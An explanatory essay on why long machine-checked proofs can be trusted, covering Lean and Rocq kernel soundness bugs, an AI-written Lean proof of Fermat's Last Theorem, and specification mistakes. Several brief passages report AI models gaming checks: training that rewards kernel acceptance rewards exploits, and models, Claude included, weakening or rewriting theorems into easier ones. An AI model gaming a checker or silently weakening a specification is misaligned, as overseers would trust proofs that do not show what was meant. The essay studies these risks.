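People often get long arguments wrong, as the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the first year after a prize for a proof was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect ones, according to Anthropic. Andrew Wiles presented what he believed was a correct proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year closing it, eventually working with his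 former student Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they need not be. At the opposite extreme, all mistakes come from a single cause. If that cause has probability e, the chance of any mistake is at most e, however many steps the argument has. Checking a proof with a kernel moves it from near the independent extreme to near the single-cause one.

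### What the kernel changes

Every step of a formal proof has to pass the same test. Suppose that the axioms are true, the kernel applies the inference rules correctly, and the machine runs the kernel as written. The rules derive only true statements from true statements, so the property "every statement accepted so far is true" holds at the start and each step preserves it. This property is an invariant, like those in the proofs about loops and seL4, and the argument doesn't depend on the number of steps. A longer proof takes longer to check, but no step in it can be wrong unless one of the three assumptions fails.

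In 2013, writing about self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky added a condition that his earlier chapter had left out. He wrote that proofs have "no significant conditionally independent per-step failure probability if their axioms are semantically true". If the axioms are true, then, the steps carry no significant separate risks that would add up as the proof gets longer. He needs the condition because a flawless derivation from a false axiom can end in a false theorem. The argument also depends on the kernel and the machine, which he doesn't mention there.

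For the argument to be useful, the part that must be right has to be small. Milner's LCF achieved this with the type system of a programming language. His first version, at Stanford, stored every proof in full and tended to run out of memory. For the second, at Edinburgh in the 1970s, he and his colleagues designed a language called ML, in which a programmer can define a type of data that only certain functions are able to create. LCF's type of theorems works like this:

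```
type thm
val mp : thm -> thm -> thm
```

The function `mp` takes the theorems "if P then Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". It fails if the two theorems it is given don't match this pattern. The kernel contains one such function for each inference rule, along with the axioms. Other code can store theorems and pass them to these functions, but ML's type checker rejects any program that would make a theorem another way. LCF could therefore discard each proof step after carrying it out. Mike Gordon, who worked on the system, compared this to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room for the next part of a proof. HOL Light's kernel has ten basic rules and is only about 400 lines of code.

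De Bruijn's Automath kept the complete proof instead. Henk Barendregt later gave the name "de Bruijn criterion" to the requirement that a prover produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. The program has to be short enough for a sceptic to read or to rewrite from scratch. Lean meets the criterion because it can export its proof terms. Keeping the proof takes memory and disk space, but it lets someone who distrusts Lean's kernel check the same proof with a different one. With an LCF-style prover, this is possible only if the prover also records its steps, which some can do.

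### Which risks grow with length

If the kernel accepts a false theorem, at least one of the three assumptions has failed. The chance of that is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

```
P(false theorem) ≤ P(kernel bug that this proof triggers)
                 + P(inconsistent axioms)
                 + P(hardware fault that affects the result)
```

The inequality holds even if the three are not independent. It leaves aside whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

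The second term doesn't depend on length, because a long proof can use the same axioms as a short one. Yudkowsky's condition is stronger than consistency, since consistent axioms can still prove some false statements. But consistency is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, because if the theorem were false, there would be a counterexample, and the arithmetic confirming it would contradict the proof.

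The first term can grow with the length of the proof, because a longer proof uses more of the kernel's code in more combinations and so is more likely to run into a bug. But if there is a 1% chance that the kernel contains a bug of this kind at all, the risk from such bugs is at most 1% for a proof of any length. If every step instead carried the same chance of a mistake, the risk would approach certainty as the proof got longer.

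Very large proofs can also exceed kernel limits that small ones never reach. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1 describe a fault in the counter that tracks references to an object in memory. The counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, and someone could have used the resulting corruption to prove a contradiction. A ten-step proof would not normally fill that much memory, so it is slightly too strong to say that a longer proof is just as reliable.

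Hardware faults depend on length in a more complicated way. A stray particle or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory. This becomes more likely the longer a program runs, although error-correcting memory repairs most such flips. Some defective processors also occasionally return wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found 3.61 defective ones in every 10,000. These rates leave out any defects that the companies' tests missed.

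At Alibaba's rate, a processor chosen at random has a 0.036% chance of being defective. If someone repeats the check on a second processor, and defects in the two are independent, the chance that both are defective is about one in 7.7 million. Even then, a false proof would pass only if both processors accepted the same false step. Repeating the check on the same machine would probably catch a stray bit flip, but a defective core might make the same mistake again.

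A fault can produce a false theorem only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance or corrupts a statement after the kernel has checked it. When every step of a proof is valid, a fault is more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a valid step. Searching for proofs is riskier, because a model may submit thousands of wrong attempts, and a fault could let any of them through. Rechecking the finished proof greatly reduces this risk, since the second check runs only on the attempt that passed.

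### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The run took eleven days, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs, and about 13 million lines of code, of which 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. Lean's kernel checks a mathematical proof like this one the same way it checks a proof about a program. If each theorem and lemma had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, about 56 of them would be wrong.

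The Claude agents made mistakes when they wrote and reviewed the statements they set out to prove, and several of those statements were false. On the last day, an agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma that morning. It had argued for one case instead of calculating it, and another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. That evening, about an hour and a half before the run finished, an agent found that it had approved another false statement. It had cancelled a multiplication where this is not valid, much as someone might conclude from x² = y² that x = y.

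The reviews saved the agents from trying to prove false statements. The correctness of the final theorem didn't depend on the reviews, because a correct kernel working from consistent axioms would not accept a proof of a lemma that calculation can show to be false. A lemma that no agent could prove would have left a gap in the proof that everyone could see.

### How people checked the Fermat proof

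The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me compiled the proof of each theorem separately, assuming the statements it relied on. This let many agents work at once, but "proved" on the platform meant only that the theorem followed from those statements. For example, if the proof of A used B and the proof of B used A, each would pass when checked alone, but neither would be established.

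The morning after the last proof was added, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform. A Claude agent had set out the requirements the night before. Each proof had to match its statement and use only its declared dependencies and Lean's standard axioms, and the dependencies could not be circular. The next day, the team built everything as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms and does not use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores.

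The team also had to check that it had proved the right theorem. Somewhere in 13 million lines, a familiar term could be defined in an unfamiliar way, so that a line that looked like Fermat's Last Theorem meant something else. A tool called comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a user gives it a file with the intended theorem, a file with the solution, and a list of permitted axioms. Here the file with the intended theorem imported only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Comparator confirmed that the theorem statements in the two files were the same, then ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again.

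This comparison matters because many of the intermediate theorems are weaker than their names suggest. For instance, the project's version of Ribet's theorem covers only the cases that the proof needs. This can't weaken the final result, because its statement doesn't mention those theorems or the definitions behind them. To know what the project proved, a reader needs to understand only one line and a few basic definitions, and can skip the other 29,510 statements.

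Finally, the team ran nanoda, a separate version of Lean's kernel written in Rust. They had patched it for speed without changing its typing rules. It accepted every declaration in the proof.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, then compiled the code and ran the checking tool himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. Buzzard thinks it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof.

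With this many separate runs, it is not plausible that a hardware fault let a false theorem pass. The axioms are the ones Mathlib relies on, so the remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Anthropic says it moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 but does not give the point release. Lean 4.33.1 came out on 21 August, four days after the run finished, and fixed several kernel bugs, including one that had let through a false proof that nanoda also accepted. If the checks used Lean 4.33.0 or earlier, both kernels could have had that bug at the time.

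The Fermat proof probably doesn't depend on the bug. The known false proofs were deliberate attempts to exploit such bugs, whereas the Fermat code, as Buzzard describes it, plainly develops the mathematics that the theorem requires. He also reports that OpenAI's models found no soundness problems in the version used, though The Next Web doesn't name the version either. Because the proof is public, anyone with a large enough computer can run it through a corrected kernel. But the chances that two kernels are wrong can't be multiplied, as they can for two unrelated processors, because the kernels implement the same rules and their developers can make the same mistake.

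A false "proof" of the same theorem is far shorter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. This proof needs a command that trusts compiled code, and Lean records that trust as a fourth axiom. Anthropic's build allows only three, so it would have rejected the proof. The 13-million-line proof is very probably correct, despite being far longer than this worthless one, because of what it relies on.

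### Does anyone have to read the proof?

An influential objection to program proofs is that people have no reason to believe a proof nobody reads. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made it in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a theorem earns belief when mathematicians discuss its proof, simplify it, connect it to other results and use it. This process finds the mistakes that referees miss. They thought proofs about programs would be so long and dull that no community would do any of this. They also doubted that real software would have short, clear specifications.

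"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" used length as part of its case against formal proof in general. It cited an estimate that formally deriving one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even if the proof could assume set theory and elementary analysis. At 50 lines a page, the Fermat proof would fill about 260,000 pages.

Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) answers the objection by separating two questions. A simple, independent program can check by calculation whether something is a valid derivation in a given logic. Deciding whether the formal statement means what people think it means takes understanding, so only people can do it. The social process is still necessary, but people can concentrate it on the kernel, the axioms and the statement. The kernel and axioms serve every proof in the system, so they receive far more attention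 than any one program's proof would.

Social checking also works poorly for long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with a large amount of computer calculation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to formalise the proof in HOL Light and Isabelle.

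De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that such proofs would be hard to read. Anthropic released the Fermat proof without comments, and according to its documentation it "has not been refereed as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. Buzzard says the formalisation adds nothing to the mathematics. Someone who wants to know why the theorem is true should still read Wiles, or an exposition of his argument.

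Their point about specifications is stronger than their point about proofs. Anyone can check a one-line statement about whole numbers, and mathematicians have been reading Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries. The abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, far fewer people have studied it, and a proof checker would not detect a mistake in it.

### Why people trust long informal proofs

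The formula for independent mistakes also makes it puzzling that anyone believes a long informal proof. If each of the 129 pages of Wiles's proof had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the formula would give a 73% chance of at least one. Yet Buzzard puts the probability that the proof is correct at 99.9%, and says most number theorists would put it at 100%.

Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo offer an explanation in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2022). They treat a proof as a network of claims and suppose that readers reason along it in both directions. A reader believes a claim more strongly if she believes the claims it follows from, and also if it leads to other claims she has reason to accept.

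A calculation shows how much the second kind of reasoning can add. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a lemma, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour, and she then confirms three of its consequences by other means. Suppose also that if the lemma were false, each consequence would have an even chance of being true, independently of the others. Each confirmation then doubles the odds, which rise to 72 to 1, or nearly 99%.

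Viteri and DeDeo applied their model to 48 proofs in Rocq and to five networks they built by hand, one of them from Wiles's proof. When the error rate per step was low enough, belief jumped to near certainty across the whole network instead of fading as the argument got longer. They call this a phase transition, like water freezing. This is a model of belief run on the structure of real proofs, so it shows how readers could become confident, but not that they do so in this way or that their confidence is always justified.

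The model partly supports De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, since using a theorem elsewhere is one way to confirm its consequences. It also shows why a kernel gives a different kind of assurance: a mathematician's confidence comes from many partial checks that could have failed separately, while a formal proof has one check, which either works for every step or may fail for any of them. Half a million lemmas that fit together are strong evidence if people have tested them by different routes, but much weaker evidence against a kernel bug if the same kernel accepted them all.

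## Where errors still enter

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to prove a false statement in Rocq and in Lean. With tips from experts, Claude found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Even one is serious, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Developers call it a soundness bug when the kernel accepts something that isn't a proof.

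### Kernel bugs in Rocq and Lean

Rocq, formerly Coq, had soundness bugs long before people used language models to look for them. Its developers keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, with a section for bugs they have not fixed.

Two recent bugs are in the part of Rocq's kernel that checks recursive functions. Such functions need checking because a proof in Rocq or Lean is a program, and the theorem is the type of value that the program returns. `False` is a statement that has no proof. Suppose someone enters this definition:

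```
def bad : False := bad
```

A program can be declared to return a proof of `False` and do nothing but call itself. It would run forever, so running it would never show that the declaration is wrong. A prover therefore has to reject recursive functions that might not stop. Rocq's kernel does this by checking that a function calls itself only on smaller inputs.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher-order argument* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a gap in the guard checker, which Rocq's developers fixed in version 9.2.0. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another gap, which was still present in that version. Lean's kernel has no guard checker. Another part of Lean translates each recursive function into a basic form of recursion that always stops, and the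 kernel checks the translation.

Lean also had a good record. *Lean4Lean*, which describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during that version's release history. But on 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which is possible because tactics are programs that Lean runs while it compiles a file. Malicious tactics could already get bad proofs accepted in cruder ways. Comparator, the tool that Anthropic's team used on the Fermat proof, was unaffected by this bug, but the next one got past it.

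### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof and reported that it used no axioms. The independent checker nanoda also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`.

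skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what went wrong. A definition of a data type can mention an argument without using it. When Lean's kernel translated certain definitions into a simpler internal form, it dropped such arguments before checking them, so a meaningless expression could hide there. The part of Lean that reads users' files does check these arguments. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could reach the bug, and so an ordinary proof would not have run into it by accident.

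Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed only a week before the Lean bug was reported. The older version of nanoda accepted the expression hidden in Kumar's proof, so a single proof got past two programs with different faults.

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that both bugs were found in the same month because models had become good enough to find them. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. If so, the bug was already there in March, when Claude found nothing in Lean's kernel.

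Lean version 4.32.2, released on the day of Gopinathan's report, included a fix (Lean, 2026). But Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "this is going to keep happening". The notes for the next release, published on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two already fixed in July (Lean, 2026). Two of the five could get past comparator when it was used without an additional checker such as nanoda.

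Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August and fixed a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had already found to be equal and combined these results. According to Lean, the result of a check could therefore depend on which checks had come before. An OpenAI agent used the bug to produce two different proofs of `False`. The argument that length doesn't matter depends on every step passing the same test, but with this bug the test could change during a proof.

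### Why search effort matters

The chance that a kernel contains a bug is only an upper limit on the risk. The actual risk is usually far lower, because the proof also has to trigger the bug:

```
P(kernel bug lets a false theorem through)
  = P(kernel has a bug) × P(proof triggers it, if there is one)
```

Suppose a kernel has a 10% chance of containing a soundness bug, and an ordinary proof has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it if it exists. The risk that the proof triggers a bug is then one in ten million. Now suppose a program generates proofs until the kernel accepts one. If the theorem is false, an accepted proof has to exploit a bug, and a good enough search will eventually find the bug if there is one. The chance of triggering an existing bug then approaches 1, so the overall risk approaches 10%.

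Length has much less effect. Thirteen million lines of ordinary mathematics may never use the odd combination of features that triggers a kernel bug, while a program written to break the kernel may need only a few dozen lines. Exploits can also arise without anyone intending to cheat, because training that rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof rewards an exploit as much as a real proof.

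How much an accepted proof should change someone's mind therefore depends on how hard a real proof would be to find. Roughly,

```
odds that the theorem is true, after acceptance
  = odds before × P(finding a real proof, if it is true)
                ÷ P(finding an exploit, if it is false)
```

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds a real proof of a routine lemma 80% of the time if the lemma is true, and an exploit one time in a million if it is false. When the checker accepts a proof, the odds that the lemma is true are multiplied by 800,000. For a famous open problem, the chance of finding a real proof if the statement is true might be only one in 1,000. If a long search has the same chance of finding an exploit when the statement is false, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. This is why a surprising result such as the Collatz disproof needs more checking than a lemma about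 lists.

Program proofs carry the same risk, because a model may be asked to prove that a faulty program is correct. Some of the problems given to Goedel-Code-Prover were of this kind, and the model could have solved them only through an exploit. The system removes many such cases by looking for counterexamples before it searches for a proof.

Brossard treats soundness bugs as a software security problem. A company might build on someone else's Lean library, and a malicious program in that library could supply false proofs. The highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, require formal verification, so a false proof could also be used as evidence for certification. He advises organisations to recheck their proofs with a corrected kernel. Rechecking needs computer time but little human work, and a valid proof should pass again.

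### Smaller kernels or more checkers

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but his title points to a difference in what the kernels contain. Lean's kernel, unlike those of Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, has built-in support for defining data types such as lists and trees. The Collatz proof exploited a mistake in that support.

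In those systems, a program outside the kernel defines lists by selecting suitable objects from existing ones. It must then prove the principle of induction for lists from the kernel's basic rules. If the program makes a mistake, its proof fails and the user gets an error message. Lean's kernel instead generated the induction principle itself and added it without checking it again. Version 4.33.1 added this check as an extra defence.

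Lean's and Rocq's kernels can run a recursive function while checking a proof, which makes it easy to prove something by calculation. A smaller kernel, with only a few simple rules, has to carry out each step of the calculation as a separate inference, which is slower.

A small kernel is also easier to prove correct. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, gives a machine-checked proof that the rules of HOL Light's kernel are sound, including its rules for introducing definitions, and that an implementation of the kernel follows those rules. We still have to trust the kernel of the prover that checked this proof. But a mistake in HOL Light's rules would now go unnoticed only if that prover had also accepted a faulty argument about them.

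De Moura's answer is to have several independent checkers. Lean has a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. It lists nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. The table shows how three checkers handled four of the bugs from July and August.

| Bug and date of Lean's fix | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
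|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument, 28 July | Affected | Current version not affected, but the older one accepted the Collatz proof | Affected |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a statement, 21 August | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Remembered comparisons, 21 August | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Overflow in a memory counter, 21 August | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |

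For each bug, at least one of the three checkers seems to have been unaffected, so running all of them would probably have exposed every false proof. Running only two would not always have been enough. Lean4lean shared the July bug with the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Designing kernels separately would reduce the risk of such common-cause errors, in which a single mistake affects several checkers.

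The Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, so Lean's developers conclude that independent checking still works if people use current versions. Their conclusion is reasonable, but someone searching for exploits can test each attempt against every public checker. An extra checker makes the search harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

### Bugs outside the kernel

Even a perfect kernel relies on other software. Lean's kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic on large whole numbers, and bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. The developers required a newer version from 21 August. For a proof about a program, the trusted base also includes whatever turns the program into machine code and runs it.

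The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits relied on a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled version. A mathematician can avoid such problems by refusing proofs that rely on compiled code, but someone who wants to run a verified program can't. If the two versions differ, the kernel can accept a true theorem about the logical definition while the compiled program does something else.

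kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a direct test of such a program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

Gopinathan, who runs the site, had Claude attack the code over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours alongside tools that detect memory misuse, and also wrote 48 malicious files based on past attacks on zlib. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but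 found two bugs elsewhere.

One error was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. An archive records how much compressed data it contains, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A tiny archive that recorded an enormous number made it crash. Nobody had stated or proved any theorems about this part. The theorem about compressing and decompressing didn't rule out the crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker can create an archive without that compressor.

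The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra bytes for its own records. A 64-bit integer can't hold 2^64 or more, so when n was close to that limit, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime could reserve about 23 bytes and then read far more data into them. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the bug.

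The absence of memory errors in the verified code is weak evidence that the proofs prevented them. Lean is designed to prevent most such errors even in unproved programs, and the unverified archive reader had none either. The tools tested for crashes and misuse of memory, and would not normally detect a wrong result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the remaining faults were than of how many the proofs had prevented.

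### Two earlier searches for bugs in verified software

Csmith, a program that Xuejun Yang and colleagues described in 2011, tests whether compilers give wrong results. It generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour, compiles each one with several compilers and compares what the compiled programs print. If one compiler disagrees with the others, it probably has a bug. Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs they reported in two widely used compilers by location:

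| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the C code | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end, which does most of the optimisation | 49 | 75 |
| Back end, which produces machine code | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

They also spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes, the kind of code that had the most bugs in GCC. But its front end, parts of which were unverified at the time, did produce wrong results. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

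One CompCert error was in the formal model of the target machine. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the model didn't limit the offset's size. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that did not exist, even though the compiler's proof was valid for the model. The assembler, which turns instructions into bits, rejected the result, so the mistake did not lead to a faulty program.

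In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading and testing the code. A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate over a network, and is hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
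| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. In one system, the verified part assumed that the network never delivered a message twice, but the connecting code used a network service that sometimes does. A bug in one verification tool could make a crash of the prover look like a successful verification.

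Neither study can show that verified code has no bugs, since testing can miss them. But Yang and colleagues tested verified and unverified compilers with the same method and found a large difference in the optimisation passes. Fonseca and colleagues had no comparison as close. Their counts also come from three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

People can also dispute what a proof covers. Symbolic Software says in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that it published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by another company, Cryspen. It says Cryspen blocked it on GitHub and closed its proposed fixes, then published a long reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Users can't tell from the word "verified" which of a library's functions the theorems cover or what those theorems require.

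### True theorems that state the wrong thing

Bugs in a proof checker's kernel can let people prove false theorems. A theorem can also have a valid proof yet not express what its author meant. The seL4 project warns that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give an example that is easy to get wrong. A function has to sort the elements of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the other elements where they are. For the input [9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 4], the elements to sort are 9, 7 and 4, so the correct output is [4, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 9]. The specification has three requirements:

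1. The output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.
2. Elements at positions not divisible by three do not change.
3. Elements at positions divisible by three are in increasing order, with equal elements allowed.

Without the first requirement, a function could return [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 2, 0]. The elements at positions 0, 3 and 6 are in order and the others haven't changed, so a proof that the function meets the specification would be valid. Without the second, a function could sort the entire list, and without the third, it could return the input unchanged.

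A specification can also be empty because its assumptions are never true. Suppose someone wants to prove that a train controller limits the power to 20 whenever the train is moving backward, and writes:

```
theorem reverse_limit (speed : Nat) (h : speed < 0) :
    power speed ≤ 20
```

In Lean, `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, none of which is below 0. The theorem is therefore true of any controller, including one that always applies full power. The specification should have used `Int`, which includes negative numbers. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader could easily miss the mistake in a specification of several thousand lines.

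Yang and colleagues tested how well six language models write specifications for 164 small Python functions. They checked each specification against test cases rather than asking whether a program could be proved to meet it, because a weak specification would pass that check. A model had to prove in Rocq that the specification allowed each correct pair of input and output, and the specification failed if the model could prove that it allowed an incorrect pair. Each function had about 756 correct pairs and ten incorrect ones.

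The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications (28%) that passed every test. Some of the other 72% may have been correct. Experts had written and reviewed a specification for each function, and with the same model as prover, only 30% of those passed even the tests on correct pairs. Most of those failures probably came from the prover, and many of the failures on the models' specifications may have too.

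The clearest fault in the models' specifications was invalid Rocq code. Rocq rejected 22% of Gemini's specifications and 85% of GPT-4o's before any testing. These errors are fairly harmless because they are easy to see. Every specification that passed all the tests on correct pairs also passed the tests on incorrect ones. So the study found no sign that models often write specifications that look right but accept wrong outputs, at least for small functions. It could have missed some, because it used only ten wrong outputs per function and a model selected which of them to try to prove.

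The results are less reassuring for larger tasks. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues on real software issues, the most common defect was a specification that left out part of what the issue required. A small function has a short description that states everything it should do, whereas a bug report usually assumes that the reader knows how the rest of the program should behave.

Jones (2026) warned in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models also sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. He gave no figures, but Claude did something similar when it weakened the CertiCoq theorem. Comparator catches such a change only if a person, not the model, wrote the file with the intended theorem.

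People can test a specification, as Yang and colleagues did, or prove that it has the consequences they expect. The seL4 team, for example, proved that their abstract specification implies integrity and confidentiality. If the specification had allowed a program to change another's data without permission, the integrity proof would have failed. But such a proof checks only the properties that someone thought to state. The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

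### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued that even a valid proof of the right theorem can't guarantee what a computer will do. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), he distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical object, from a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. A proof can establish what follows from certain premises about an algorithm or an abstract machine. But only observation can support the claim that a real machine behaves like the abstract one, and it can never make that claim certain. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification of how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

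The seL4 developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that people have to validate them by other means. Their theorem doesn't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. The proof also leaves out some low-level code, such as the code that manages the processor's caches, and people have reviewed that code by hand.

Proofs are still useful even though Fetzer's argument rules out certainty. If a program violates a property that was proved, either an assumption was false or the checking went wrong, whereas a fault in an unproved program could be anywhere in the program or the machine. People can list the assumptions and concentrate their tests on them. Many programs also share assumptions, so one test of a processor's multiplier is relevant to every proof that relies on it.

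Fonseca and colleagues found that most of the 16 bugs were at the edges of the verified code, so they built a set of tests aimed at those places. The tests could automatically detect 13 of the bugs.

The tests of the assumptions can still miss faults, as Intel's tests of the Pentium did. People may also fail to list an assumption because it seems too obvious to mention. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips just by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, is missing from any model in which memory changes only when a program writes to it, and an attacker can cause it deliberately. Once people knew about Rowhammer, they could test memory chips for it, but a proof based on the old model could not have revealed the problem.

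## What a proof assumes about its axioms

A correctness proof relies on the axioms of the prover's logic as well as on assumptions about hardware, and no test of a machine can confirm the axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, a proof guarantees nothing, even when the kernel and the hardware are perfect.

Suppose the axioms prove both P and "not P", and let Q be any statement at all, such as "the 1993 Pentium divides correctly". Four steps then prove Q:

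1. P.
2. Not P.
3. P or Q. This follows from step 1.
4. Q. One of the two holds by step 3, and step 2 rules out P.

Axioms are consistent if they never lead to a contradiction. They are sound if they prove only true statements, which is a stronger property. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, illustrate the difference with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, then it remains consistent when the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added, even though the new axiom is false. Bresolin and Mamino remark that a proof in this enlarged theory would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion was true.

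### What a prover cannot certify about itself

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem makes sense because a theory's consistency can be expressed as a statement about numbers. A proof is a text, one can encode any text as a number, and checking the proof is a calculation on that number. "This theory is consistent" then becomes "no number encodes a proof in the theory that 0 = 1".

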